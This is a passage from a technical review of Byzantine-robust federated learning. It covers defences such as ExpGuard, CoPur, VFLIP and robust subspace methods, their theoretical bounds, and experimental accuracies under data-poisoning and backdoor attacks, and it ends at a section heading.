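The nine all gave the same random label for any one image, so they often outvoted the honest participants on that image. But no model can predict a random label from a new image. So the server can at best learn the honest prediction mixed with an equal probability for every class, which lowers its confidence but keeps the classes in the same order. The same reasoning explained why noise in the context embedding need not mislead an encoder.

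The comparison makes parameter sharing look worse than it would be with merely uninformative participants. A participant with random data would start from the shared model and train it badly, rather than replace every weight with noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, two participants sending it would shift each averaged weight by about 0.07, while weights in the widest layers of a ResNet-18 typically start at around 0.02. A fairer test would give the same participants random labels under both methods. Roux and colleagues note that bad predictions can also be used to compute bad gradients for FedAvg, but leave that experiment for later.

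All participants also had data from the same distribution, and each result comes from two random seeds. FedDistill needs suitable public data, which was hard to find. For CIFAR-100, the researchers tried two public image sets without success, then used the private training images as the public set. The server also had to train a new model from scratch every round, because otherwise inaccurate predictions in the early rounds made its model permanently worse.

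### Tailored predictions and ExpGuard

Limiting each message does not prevent many plausible messages from causing harm together. Roux and colleagues mention the artist Simon Weckert, who walked around Berlin with 99 smartphones. Google Maps displayed a traffic jam and rerouted cars, although no single phone's data was unusual.

They also designed two stronger attacks, in which bad participants see the honest predictions and systematically contradict them. The second also uses knowledge of which classes resemble each other. Unlike random labels, the attackers' predictions depend on what is in the image, so the server's model can learn them. The table shows percent accuracy on CINIC-10 when nine of the 20 participants are bad. Cronus, an earlier defence, discards the half of the predictions that look most like outliers.

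| Bad participants' answers | Plain mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Contradict honest predictions | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| Contradict them using class similarity | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

ExpGuard, the defence Roux and colleagues propose, judges each participant on all its predictions so far. In every round, the server gives participant $i$ an outlier score $\sigma_i$ for its predictions on the whole public set. In the best version, it finds the direction in which the predictions vary most and measures how far each participant lies along it. It then updates the participant's weight

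$$p_i \leftarrow p_i\, e^{-\sigma_i}$$

and takes a weighted average of the predictions. If a bad participant scores 0.5 more than the others in every round, its relative weight after ten rounds is $e^{-5}$, or less than 1%.

The same arithmetic could also reduce the weight of an honest participant with unusual data. If its score is 0.3 higher every round, it ends with 5% of the normal weight. The tests could not reveal this problem, because all the honest participants had similar data.

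Bad participants can also disguise themselves by staying within the range of honest predictions. This makes their attacks less effective against a plain mean but more effective against the defences. ExpGuard's accuracy on CINIC-10 fell to about 73% under disguised versions of both attacks, and the plain mean did slightly better. ExpGuard is still the better choice when the type of attack isn't known in advance, because its lowest accuracy in these CINIC-10 tests was 72.9%, against 45.9% for the mean.

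### How far can one embedding move the others?

In Osmotic Learning, the diffuser averages embeddings, and nothing in the published method limits their magnitude. Suppose one of four participants sends 40 in the first coordinate every hour. This moves the target by 10 in that coordinate, and the others can easily learn to match the shift because it is constant. Their embeddings then look like the $(10, x)$ and $(10, y)$ from the discussion of accuracy, which scored about 0.998 without sharing any information. One participant could therefore raise the measured alignment while hiding the signal, just by sending a large constant.

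Scaling every embedding to length 1 prevents this. Any two such embeddings are at most 2 apart, so a fraction $\delta$ of bad participants can move the mean by at most $2\delta$, not much more than the $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$ for predictions. If the honest embeddings all point the same way and fewer than half the participants are bad, the mean can turn by at most $\arcsin\big(\delta/(1-\delta)\big)$. That is 6 degrees with 10% bad participants, 25 degrees with 30% and 55 degrees with 45%. When the honest embeddings differ, they partly cancel and the mean is easier to turn.

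Scaling all embeddings to the same length restores full influence to a broken sensor whose embeddings have shrunk almost to zero. Clipping only the long embeddings avoids this problem but requires choosing a length limit.

Participants with a horizontal split can send much less. In prototype learning, which *PPFPL* (2025) adapts to resist data poisoning, each participant sends one average embedding per class, called a prototype. The server averages these across participants into global prototypes, and everyone aligns their embeddings to them. If a fraction $\delta$ of the participants have labels unrelated to their data, each of them will send nearly the same prototype for every class. The distances between the global prototypes are then multiplied by $1-\delta$, but their arrangement stays the same. The damage is again mild, as long as nobody sends a very large prototype.

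### Harm after training ends

A vertical split often calls for a different design. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mall that wants to predict what its customers will buy, with help from a video platform and a bank that serve the same people. For each customer, each of the three companies computes an embedding, and a top model makes the prediction from the three embeddings joined end to end. The mall holds the labels, so it computes the gradient of the loss for each embedding and returns it to the company that produced the embedding, which then updates its encoder.

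Joining embeddings protects the system from a participant that is uninformative from the start. If the video platform sends noise throughout training, the top model can learn to give the platform's embedding almost no weight, whereas a plain mean weights all participants equally.

However, if the model does give a participant weight, there is no averaging to dilute its embedding. In a linear top model, participant $i$ contributes $W_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is its embedding and $W_i$ the weights the model has learned for it. A bad embedding therefore has its full effect however many others take part, and a participant that was more useful in training can do more harm.

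It will also have many opportunities, because the mall needs fresh embeddings from the platform and the bank for every new customer. In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a company that trains honestly and then tampers with its embeddings at prediction time. With one such company and one honest partner, average accuracy over four datasets fell from 84.3% to 49.8% when the company tampered with every prediction. Embeddings can also become misleading without malice, for example if a sensor breaks after training. According to Huang and colleagues, companies are commonly paid per prediction, which also gives them a reason to save on computation.

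### Repairing bad embeddings

The robust rules in the previous section can't simply replace the top model, because they compare messages that should be similar. A bank's embedding and a video platform's may not resemble each other, and may even differ in length. But they are usually related, and a server can learn that relationship.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *CoPur*, do this with an autoencoder trained on clean embeddings from all participants together. When a new set of embeddings $h$ arrives, the server looks for a repaired set $l$ that solves

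$$\min_l \sum_i \|h_i - l_i\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(E(l)) = l$$

where $E$ and $D$ are the autoencoder's two halves. The constraint means that $l$ must be a combination the autoencoder can reproduce, so it should look like clean data. The distances are unsquared, so the solution tends to match most participants exactly and leave the whole discrepancy with a few.

Suppose four sensors each send one number, and clean data always has the form $(s, 2s, s, s)$. The true values are $(1, 2, 1, 1)$, but the fourth sensor sends 100. Choosing $s$ to minimize the sum of absolute differences between the sent values and this form gives the correct answer, $s=1$, whereas minimizing the sum of squared differences gives $s \approx 15$.

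Now suppose the second number is always four times the others, so the true values are (1, 4, 1, 1), and the second sensor sends 400. Choosing $s=1$ changes the received values by a total of 396, while $s=100$ changes them by only 297, so the method picks $s=100$ and wrongly changes the three honest sensors' values from 1 to 100. Liu and colleagues prove that recovery is exact if the honest embeddings always account for more than half of the difference between any two clean combinations. When all the clean embeddings are identical, the method reduces to the geometric median and tolerates any bad minority. Protection therefore depends on overlap between participants, because if only one participant has some piece of information, nobody else's embedding can restore it.

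In the experiments, the ExtraSensory data came from ten groups of sensors on a person's phone and watch, and the task was to tell whether the person was sitting. The NUS-WIDE data consisted of photographs with text, divided among four participants. With one bad participant, accuracy on NUS-WIDE was 4.5% without a defence, 81.3% with a simple pass through an autoencoder and 83.7% with CoPur. On ExtraSensory, the figures were 40.4%, 53.6% and 79.0%. So the evidence that CoPur improves on the simple pass comes mostly from ExtraSensory, where the test set had only 465 samples from one user. Accuracy on ExtraSensory stayed high with three bad participants out of ten and dropped clearly with four.

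*Supplemental Material for CoPur* proves that the search leaves the embeddings unchanged when no participant is bad. The top model still receives the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, so accuracy may drop slightly.

CoPur assumes clean training data, which is reasonable if one owner controls all the sensors but less so for separate companies. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that learns from the embeddings of the last training epoch, even if some are bad. Its autoencoder learns to predict each participant's embedding from all the others together and from each other participant alone. At prediction time, the server uses each participant's embedding to predict every other's. Each prediction for participant $i$ that is much further off than was usual in training counts as a vote against $i$. The server drops any embedding with votes from more than half the participants,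 then rebuilds the full set from the rest.

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP against participants that plant a hidden trigger during training to force a chosen answer later. VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. With one attacker among four participants, accuracy on ordinary data dropped by 1.5 to 2.8 points, depending on the dataset. With three attackers among eight, it dropped by 2.6 to 3.9 points, and attacks still succeeded between 3% and 17% of the time.

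VFLIP detects changes, so it would probably not flag a sensor that was already broken during training. The other embeddings never predicted that sensor's noise well, and the detection threshold allows for that prediction error.

It also did badly in Huang and colleagues' tests, where it caught only 31% of tampered predictions. When half of all predictions were tampered with, about half of its alarms were false, which is no better than flagging at random. The tampering was designed to keep embeddings close to their untampered values. The tests also had only two participants, and neither could ever receive enough votes under the published voting rule, so Huang and colleagues presumably adapted the rule. With two participants and no other evidence, voting probably cannot establish which one is wrong.

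Their own solution is to audit the computation. A protected area of the company's hardware recomputes a random selection of the company's predictions and checks that the data and model match versions recorded earlier. If the company tampers with more than 5.4% of its predictions, about 166 random checks detect this with a probability of 99.99%, since $0.946^{166} \approx 0.0001$. The recorded model was tested for performance beforehand, but the audit doesn't show that the recorded data were accurate.

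### Combining answers from separate models

Participants can skip joint training and send only their own models' predictions. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement for horizontally split data. For each query, every participant sends class probabilities, but up to $f$ of the $n$ participants may send arbitrary but valid probabilities. The set of bad participants can change from one query to the next, so a defence based on past behaviour, like ExpGuard, doesn't work.

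The server could use a trimmed mean and pick the class with the highest value. But being close to the honest average is not enough, because a tiny error can change which class comes first when two are nearly tied. Dhasade and colleagues prove that the answer is safe if the honest average favours its top class by at least

$$\frac{2\,\sigma_x\,\big(\sqrt{f} + \sqrt{n\kappa}\big)}{\sqrt{n-f}}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the participants' uncorrupted probabilities for the class on which they vary most. With the paper's $\kappa$ for the trimmed mean, the required margin is about $5.6\,\sigma_x$ when four of 17 participants are bad and $0.7\,\sigma_x$ when one of 100 is. A margin can't exceed 1, so with four bad participants of 17 the guarantee covers only queries on which the honest models nearly agree.

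One alternative is a trained aggregator. A small network turns each participant's probabilities into an embedding, the server averages these embeddings, and a second network turns the average into an answer. Because the order of the participants doesn't affect the answer, there are only 2,380 ways to choose four bad participants out of 17, rather than 57,120. Training samples some of these choices and, for each one, searches for damaging probabilities that the bad participants could send. At prediction time, the server uses a trimmed mean instead of the average.

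The next table shows percent accuracy under the worst of six attacks, when four of the 17 participants are bad and the data is moderately uneven. AG-News is a set of news articles sorted by topic.

| Dataset | Plain mean | Best fixed robust rule | Trained aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.6 | 27.8 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3 | 44.9 | 49.6 |
| AG-News | 54.9 | 55.3 | 77.5 |

The fixed rules were hardly better than the plain mean on two of the three datasets. Under one of the milder attacks on CIFAR-10, the coordinate-wise median scored 56.7% and the mean 65.4%, so ignoring honest but unusual participants lowers accuracy here too. The trained aggregator needs labelled data at the server, which many federated systems don't have. The researchers set aside 10% of the training set for this purpose.

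Dhasade and colleagues also tested CoPur, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to random guessing when the number of bad participants rose from one to four, or when they amplified their messages 16 times. It held up better on CIFAR-100. The researchers attribute the failure to CoPur's use of raw scores, the numbers a model produces before converting them to probabilities, which can be arbitrarily large. The failure is somewhat surprising because all the participants classify the same item and their answers overlap a great deal, which should suit CoPur.

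## Does giving each participant its own output layer make the shared part safer?

Robust rules do badly when honest participants disagree, and personal output layers help by removing much of that disagreement. These layers do not stop harmful messages, though, and most of the improvement in published tests seems to come from personal models fitting local data better, which they would do even without attackers.

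In this design, participants share one encoder, and each keeps a private output layer, called a head, that turns embeddings into predictions for its own task. Participants send only their encoder updates to the server.

### Why honest updates start to agree

Suppose two participants each predict traffic on their own road from two weather readings, rain and wind, which are independent and have variance 1. Only rain affects traffic. On the first road, each unit of rain adds two units of traffic. On the second, each unit of rain removes one unit of traffic because people stay at home.

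A single shared model has to use the same slope for both roads, and the best compromise is 0.5. At that slope, the gradient of the squared error is −3 for the first road and 3 for the second. The two cancel in the average, but neither shrinks with more training. A robust rule has to tolerate honest messages that far apart, which makes an attacker's messages harder to detect.

Each road now has its own slope as its head, and the shared encoder outputs one number, $z = \cos\theta \cdot \text{rain} + \sin\theta \cdot \text{wind}$. The encoder is right when $\theta = 0$. If road $i$ has true slope $w_i$, its best head is $w_i \cos\theta$, and its gradient for the encoder is $w_i^2 \sin 2\theta$. When the encoder is off by 30 degrees, the two roads' gradients are 3.5 and 0.9. They have the same sign even though the roads react to rain in opposite ways. At 5 degrees the gradients are 0.7 and 0.2,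 and at 0 degrees both are zero.

Toso and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that every honest participant's labels follow

$$Y = h_i^\star\,\phi_{B^\star}(X) + \text{noise}$$

where $\phi_{B^\star}$ is an encoder with parameters $B^\star$ that suits everyone and $h_i^\star$ is a head that suits only participant $i$. A participant's encoder gradient depends on its prediction errors. Once the encoder is right and the head fits, only label noise is left in those errors, and it averages zero. The honest gradients then differ very little, and since the error of an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule is limited by that difference, the rule has little left to get wrong.

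### The algorithm and its guarantee

In each round, the server sends out the current encoder. Each participant fits its head on one batch of data while holding the encoder fixed. It then holds the head fixed, computes the encoder's gradient on a second batch, blends this gradient with those it computed in earlier rounds, and sends the result to the server. The server combines these messages with a robust rule and updates the encoder. An attacker can send the server any message, but it cannot directly change another participant's head.

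Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the main theorem says that with high probability

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|^2 \lesssim \frac{\Delta_0}{\sqrt{T}} + \kappa\left(\frac{d_{rep}}{\tau H} + \frac{d_{head}}{\tau}\right)\sigma^2 + \left(\kappa + \kappa^2 + \frac{1+\kappa}{H}\right)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $g_t$ is the expected encoder gradient of the honest group in round $t$, $T$ is the number of rounds, $H$ is the number of honest participants and $\tau$ is the number of records in a batch.

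The first term comes from a poor starting point, $\Delta_0$. The second comes from label noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and bad participants increase it through $\kappa$. The third comes from $\sigma_g^2$, the random variation in gradients computed on small samples. More rounds reduce the first and third terms, and more records per batch reduce the second.

The bound with separate output layers lacks the $4\kappa\zeta^2$ term in the earlier bound for a single shared model, which no amount of data or training removes. A companion paper, *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), derives a similar bound for a single shared model that still includes a term for the differences between participants' true parameters.

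The noise term is larger than it looks because, in the full theorem, $d_{head}$ is the size of the head or the encoder, whichever is larger. The encoder in the CIFAR-10 test has roughly 300,000 weights and each participant had 500 training images, so $d_{head}/\tau$ would be about 600 even if a batch contained all of them. Adding honest participants doesn't reduce this part. The theorem therefore shows which errors can fade, but it doesn't predict a real network's accuracy.

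It also needs the strong assumptions that training starts close to the right encoder and stays there, that every head fits its batch exactly, and that participants draw fresh records each round. The bad share must also be small enough to keep $\kappa$ below a threshold. For a single shared model, the companion paper replaces a limit on $\kappa$ with a minimum number of records, but it is an open question whether that also works with personal heads.

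The assumption that one encoder suits every honest participant matters most. Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Personalized Federated Learning*, had already shown that if some shared part lets everyone fit their data perfectly, training can converge to the exact solution despite a few Byzantine participants. They point out that making the personal part large enough always satisfies this condition. In the extreme case, everything is personal and nobody cooperates. They leave open how to find the right split between shared and personal parts.

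### Tests with five attackers

Toso and colleagues compared personal heads with a single shared model. In both cases, they used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum or the trimmed mean. They tested on CIFAR-10, where each participant had images from two classes, and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. Each round had 50 honest and five Byzantine participants.

In the ALIE attack ("A Little Is Enough"), all five send the mean of the honest updates plus 1.5 standard deviations in every coordinate. In the Mimic attack, all five copy one honest participant's update, so that update in effect counts six times.

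Personal heads raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points, depending on the attack and the rule. Under Mimic, for example, it rose from about 47% to 88.5%. On FEMNIST, accuracy rose by 18.9 to 22.1 points, from 70–73% to about 92%. These figures are for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The proof covers squared loss but not cross-entropy, and squared loss gave similar results.

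The third test was to predict exam scores at 139 London schools, with 20 honest schools and five Byzantine participants per round. Personal heads reduced the squared error by 3.5% to 17.7%. The smallest reduction was under the Mimic attack, where the error fell from 0.653 to 0.630. That difference is about as large as the variation between the three runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

### How much of the gain comes from personalisation?

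The CIFAR-10 split comes from *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* by Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), who tested a similar method, FedRep, without attackers. The table shows some of their accuracies, in percent. Their FEMNIST test used only ten letters, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer FEMNIST test.

| Method, no attackers | CIFAR-10, two classes each | FEMNIST, ten letters |
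|---|---|---|
| Single shared model | 42.7 | 51.6 |
| Single model, then each participant refits the head | 87.7 | 72.4 |
| Shared encoder with personal heads (FedRep) | 87.7 | 78.6 |
| Each participant trains alone | 89.8 | 60.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the single model did slightly worse here without attackers than with five attackers in the newer tests. The training details differ, but almost all of the 40-point gain must come from personalisation. Participants were tested only on their own two classes, so guessing between those two gives 50% accuracy. A local head immediately learns which two classes its participant has, whereas the shared model has to choose among ten.

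In this test, participants that trained alone had the highest accuracy, so a participant worried about attackers could have left without losing accuracy. On FEMNIST, leaving would have lowered its accuracy by about 18 points, which makes FEMNIST a much better test of whether collaboration is still useful under attack.

*Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Le and Moothedath, 2025) reports results with and without attackers. Its method, BR-MTRL, predates that of Toso and colleagues and works in much the same way, except that participants send encoder parameters instead of gradients and the server combines them with the geometric median or Krum. The attackers add Gaussian noise to their parameters. The table gives percent accuracy, and the attacked models in the fourth and fifth columns use the geometric median.

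| Participants (bad), classes each | Single model, no attack | Heads, no attack | Single model, attacked | Heads, attacked | Heads, attacked, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 100 (20), 2 | 40.1 | 87.7 | 36.4 | 72.9 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10: 100 (20), 5 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 41.8 | 58.6 | 32.7 |
| CIFAR-10: 1,000 (100), 2 | 36.7 | 80.8 | 31.8 | 75.9 | 58.2 |
| FEMNIST: 150 (50), 3 | 50.4 | 76.6 | 38.4 | 55.3 | 35.3 |

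With a plain mean, personal heads gave almost no protection. The 52.1% in the first row and the 35.3% in the last are barely better than guessing among a participant's own two or three classes.

The robust rule restored much of the accuracy, but the advantage of personal heads was no larger under attack than without one. On FEMNIST it shrank from 26 points to 17. In every row, the models with personal heads also lost at least as many points to the attack as the single models did. With Krum, however, the models with heads lost slightly less in two of the four tests. The single models had less accuracy to lose, so this comparison is somewhat biased against personal heads, but it gives little evidence that they make the encoder safer.

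The best evidence that personal heads make the shared part safer is the FEMNIST test by Toso and colleagues under the Mimic attack. With only ten honest participants and five bad ones, accuracy with personal heads stayed near 90%, and it approached the attack-free level as the number of honest participants grew. The single model was well below that level and did much worse when there were few honest participants. This fits the theory, because copying one honest update does little harm if all honest updates are similar. But for the same reason, personal heads should help more against Mimic than against any other attack.

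A useful comparison that is missing would train a single model with a robust rule and then have each participant refit only the head. Without attackers, this method matched FedRep on CIFAR-10 and came within about six points on FEMNIST. If it also did well under attack, there would be less reason to keep heads personal during training.

Encoder quality matters most to participants with too little data to train their own encoder. Le and Moothedath held back ten participants, trained the encoder on the rest, and then had the newcomers train only their output layers for ten epochs. The newcomers did much worse with an encoder trained under attack using plain mean aggregation than with one trained without an attack. Aggregating with the geometric median or Krum recovered some of the lost performance. Newcomers that trained entirely alone also did poorly.

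Participants can also limit how much they collaborate without splitting the model. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024), each participant gives weight $1-\lambda$ to its own loss and $\lambda$ to the honest group's average loss. It can only estimate that average, using a robust rule. For mean estimation, the best $\lambda$ under the paper's bound is close to $1/(1+\kappa)$ when honest participants are alike and falls towards zero as they differ more. In a simulation with 150 bad participants out of 600, the right $\lambda$ halved the error of learning alone. In other settings, full collaboration was worse than learning alone.

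### Attacks that work through the encoder

A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted during training, like those used to test VFLIP. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested one that hides an approaching engine failure. Four simulated airline operators jointly trained a model to predict how long their engines would last.

With plain averaging, the backdoor worked 94.9% of the time, and accuracy on normal data did not noticeably change. Personal heads alone gave no protection. When the server also used Krum on the encoder, the backdoor's success rate fell to 2.8%, and accuracy dropped slightly. Mitra and colleagues warn that an attacker who targeted particular layers could probably evade Krum.

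This seems to contradict *FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which reports that honest participants' image classifiers resisted backdoors even when 90% of participants were malicious. *FL-PLAS* also shares only the encoder and averages it without a robust rule.

A likely explanation is that the two backdoors affect the encoder differently. If the encoder represents the trigger as a separate feature, only the attacker's head has learned to respond to it, and an honest head may be unaffected. But if the encoder maps a failing engine to the same embedding as a healthy one, every honest head will classify it as healthy. An attacker who knows that heads are private has good reason to choose the second kind of backdoor.

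### What happens with random or unrelated data?

None of these tests includes a participant that follows the protocol with useless data, but the theory suggests that random labels should do little harm. In the two-road example, a third road with purely random traffic has a true slope of zero. Its best head is zero, so its encoder gradient, $w^2 \sin 2\theta$, is also zero. The model used by Toso and colleagues allows such a participant, since it does not require every honest participant's true head to be nonzero.

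With 20 such participants out of 50, a plain average would move the encoder at about 60% of its normal speed, as with free-riders. Robust rules are less predictable, because many messages close to zero look like agreement that the encoder needs no further change. Krum on its own might well choose one of those messages.

Such participants also weaken the guarantee. The proof uses a quantity $\mu_3$, an average over honest participants that measures how much their heads jointly reveal about the encoder. A participant whose head is zero contributes nothing to $\mu_3$. If half the honest participants have random labels, $\mu_3$ halves, and with everything else unchanged, the largest permitted $\kappa$ falls to between a quarter and a half of its former value. The group can then tolerate fewer Byzantine participants, even though the participants with random labels send nothing harmful.

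In practice, the head won't be exactly zero. A linear head on a 64-number embedding would explain about 13% of the variance in 500 random labels by chance. If the participant used the same records to compute the encoder's gradient, that gradient would push the encoder to help memorise noise. The second batch is meant to prevent this. The head's predictions are wrong on new random labels, so the gradient mostly pushes towards smaller outputs. This is a mild push towards collapse, and it weakens as batches grow. If participants reuse their data from round to round, as they normally would, the two batches are not fully separate.

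A participant whose data is unrelated but predictable, like the tide gauge, is a bigger problem. Suppose a third participant's labels depend only on wind, with a slope of 3. Its head fits well, and its encoder gradient is $-9\sin 2\theta$. With the encoder off by 30 degrees, the three gradients are 3.5, 0.9 and −7.8. Their mean is about −1.2, so plain averaging would turn the encoder away from rain and towards wind, until the two road heads received no information about rain.

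An encoder with two outputs could represent both rain and wind without conflict. With only one output, the personal heads don't help, because the participant with the most predictable labels influences the encoder most. The robust rule does help, at least while such participants are a minority. The median of the three gradients is 0.9, which still moves the encoder towards rain.

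## How large a share of unrelated participants can be tolerated?

The encoder's capacity matters more than the share of unrelated participants. An encoder with two outputs, for example, can represent both rain and wind. In linear regression, where parts of the question have provable answers, one method still did better than learning alone when 80% of the participants were unrelated to the rest. The method needs enough honest participants to cover everything they have in common, and it gains little if the unrelated ones spread over many directions. Methods that look for a single centre tolerate a much smaller share of unrelated participants.

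### A linear version of the shared encoder

Suppose we predict traffic on each of 100 roads from the same 50 kinds of weather readings, recorded at that road. Each road has a coefficient vector of 50 slopes, one per reading. If weather affects traffic only through five combinations of readings, such as wetness or visibility, all these vectors lie in one five-dimensional subspace. If we know the subspace, we have to estimate only five numbers for each road instead of 50.

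Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, add contamination to this model. There are $T$ participants, each with $n$ records of $p$ features. The coefficient vector of an honest participant $t$ is

$$\beta^{(t)} = A^{(t)}\theta^{(t)}$$

where $A^{(t)}$ has $r$ perpendicular columns of length 1 that describe the subspace, and $\theta^{(t)}$ holds the participant's own $r$ numbers. In the terms of the previous section, $A^{(t)}$ is a linear encoder and $\theta^{(t)}$ is a personal head. The remaining participants, a share $\varepsilon$ of the total, may have any data at all.

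Honest participants' subspaces may differ slightly. The number $h$ limits how far any of them lies from the best central subspace $\bar A$:

$$\min_{\bar A}\ \max_{t\ \text{honest}} \big\|A^{(t)}A^{(t)\top} - \bar A\bar A^{\top}\big\|_2 \le h$$

This is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces. If $h=0$, all honest participants share one subspace, and $h=0.1$ allows angles of up to about 6 degrees.

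Honest participants also have to be varied. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) gives an example, translated here to roads. If 99 roads react only to rain and one reacts only to wind, the subspace has two dimensions, but only one road provides information about the second. Even the best method then finds the subspace with an error of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, the same order as one road's error when it learns alone. The proofs below therefore assume that the honest group has a minimum strength, $\sigma_{\min}$, in each of the $r$ directions. This requires at least $r$ honest participants, whatever their share of the total.

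### Keeping every strong direction

Huang, Feng and Ying (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination*, propose a method called RAS, which has three steps:

1. Each participant fits an ordinary regression to its own data.
2. A server places the $T$ estimated coefficient vectors side by side in a matrix, divides it by $\sqrt{T}$ and computes its singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a strength (its singular value). The server keeps every direction whose strength reaches a threshold $\tau$, and each participant refits its regression using only those directions.
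3. Each participant then adjusts the result to its own data, with a penalty for moving away from it.

Suppose ten participants each have readings of rain, wind and tide. Three are honest roads that react only to rain, with slopes of 2, −1 and 2. The other seven react only to the tide, with a slope of 3. If we ignore estimation error, the strength of a direction is the root mean square of the slopes along it, which is 0.95 for rain, 0 for wind and 2.5 for the tide. With a threshold of 0.3, the server keeps rain and tide. Each honest road then fits two slopes to its own traffic, and the slope for the tide is about zero.

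The coordinate-wise median of the same ten vectors is (0, 0, 3), which contains no rain. A decomposition that kept only the strongest direction would also return the tide.

### Why can't a bad majority hide the honest directions?

In an average, a bad message can cancel an honest one. But the squared strength of a direction $u$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(u\cdot\hat\beta^{(t)}\big)^2$$

and no term in this sum can be negative. Bad participants can therefore dilute the honest contribution by increasing $T$, but they can't cancel it.

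The proof by Huang and colleagues builds on this. If the server discards a direction, the strength of the whole group along it is below $\tau$, so the honest participants' part of that strength is below $\tau$ too. Yet the honest participants have a strength of at least $\sigma_{\min}\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ along every direction of their true subspace. The server can therefore lose only a small part of the subspace, of order

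$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma_{\min}\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}$$

once estimation errors are included. The kept directions don't have to match the honest ones individually, as long as together they contain them.

This doesn't contradict the one-half limit for aggregators, which applies to rules that must return a single answer. In subspace recovery, for example, *List-Decodable Subspace Recovery* (2020) states that a subspace can be identified uniquely only if the honest share is above one half. Below that, an algorithm can still return a short list of candidates. Raghavendra and Yau's *List Decodable Subspace Recovery* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm that returns on the order of $1/\alpha$ candidates, where $\alpha$ is the honest share of the data. At least one of them overlaps meaningfully with the true subspace.

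RAS returns one larger subspace instead of a list, but it also lets each participant choose which of the kept directions to use. Participants can base this choice on their own records, which provide information that an aggregator lacks.

Keeping the bad participants' directions means everyone has to fit more parameters. If the bad participants' estimates span $r_{out}$ dimensions, the server keeps at most $r + r_{out}$ directions, or fewer if the two subspaces overlap. In the worst case, each bad participant adds a new direction, and with enough of them the server keeps all $p$ directions and collaboration no longer helps. An attacker trying to do the most damage would therefore spread its participants over many directions.

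### The error bound and the fallback

For honest coefficient vectors of length about 1, the error of an honest participant is, up to constant factors, at most

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k^\star}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}\sqrt{\frac{pr}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{r}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}} + \sqrt{r}\,h,\ \ \sqrt{\frac{p+\log T}{n}}\right\}$$

with high probability. Here $k^\star$ is the largest number of directions the server might keep. The second term is the cost of finding the subspace, and it's the only one that depends directly on the share of bad participants. The table works it out for 100 participants with 100 records each, 50 features and a five-dimensional honest subspace.

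| Contamination $\varepsilon$ | Honest participants | $1/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 2.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.50 |

Since $(1-\varepsilon)T$ is the number of honest participants, the second term is $\sqrt{pr/n}$ divided by the square root of that number. This term is therefore the same for 20 honest participants out of 100 as for 20 out of 20. Huang and colleagues slightly understate the requirements when they write that their method only requires $\varepsilon < 1$, because their theorem also needs the honest directions to be clearly stronger than the threshold.

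The bound is more useful for describing trends than for predicting who gains. With every constant set to 1, the first option in the example is 0.82 even without contamination, higher than the 0.74 for learning alone.

Adding participants reduces the second term but not $\sqrt{r/n}$, which may partly result from using plain regression estimates. Cai and colleagues give an example with no bad participants in which decomposing such estimates doesn't converge to the right subspace, however many participants join, because the estimation errors are larger in some directions than in others. Rescaling the estimates first removes this bias, but their analysis doesn't cover outliers.

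The second option in the bound, $\sqrt{(p+\log T)/n}$, is essentially the error of learning alone. It comes from the third step of RAS, which guards against negative transfer, the case in which collaborating leaves a participant worse off. The participant minimises

$$f^{(t)}(\beta) + \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\big\|\beta - \hat\beta_{shared}^{(t)}\big\|_2$$

where $f^{(t)}$ is its own regression loss and $\hat\beta_{shared}^{(t)}$ is its estimate from the second step.

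Suppose a road's own estimate of a single slope is 1.9, its loss is half the squared distance from that estimate, and the penalty weight $\gamma/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.3. If the shared estimate is 2.1, the road's final estimate is also 2.1. If the shared estimate is −50, the final estimate is 1.6. The final estimate is never more than 0.3 from the road's own, however bad the shared one is.

The theory sets $\gamma/\sqrt{n}$ to the same order as the error of learning alone, so the final error can't exceed that order. This is slightly weaker than guaranteeing that no participant does worse than it would alone, because the constant could be above 1. The same limit applies to outliers whose own data follow a linear model, such as a road with accurate data but unusual traffic.

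### Simulations with up to 80% contamination

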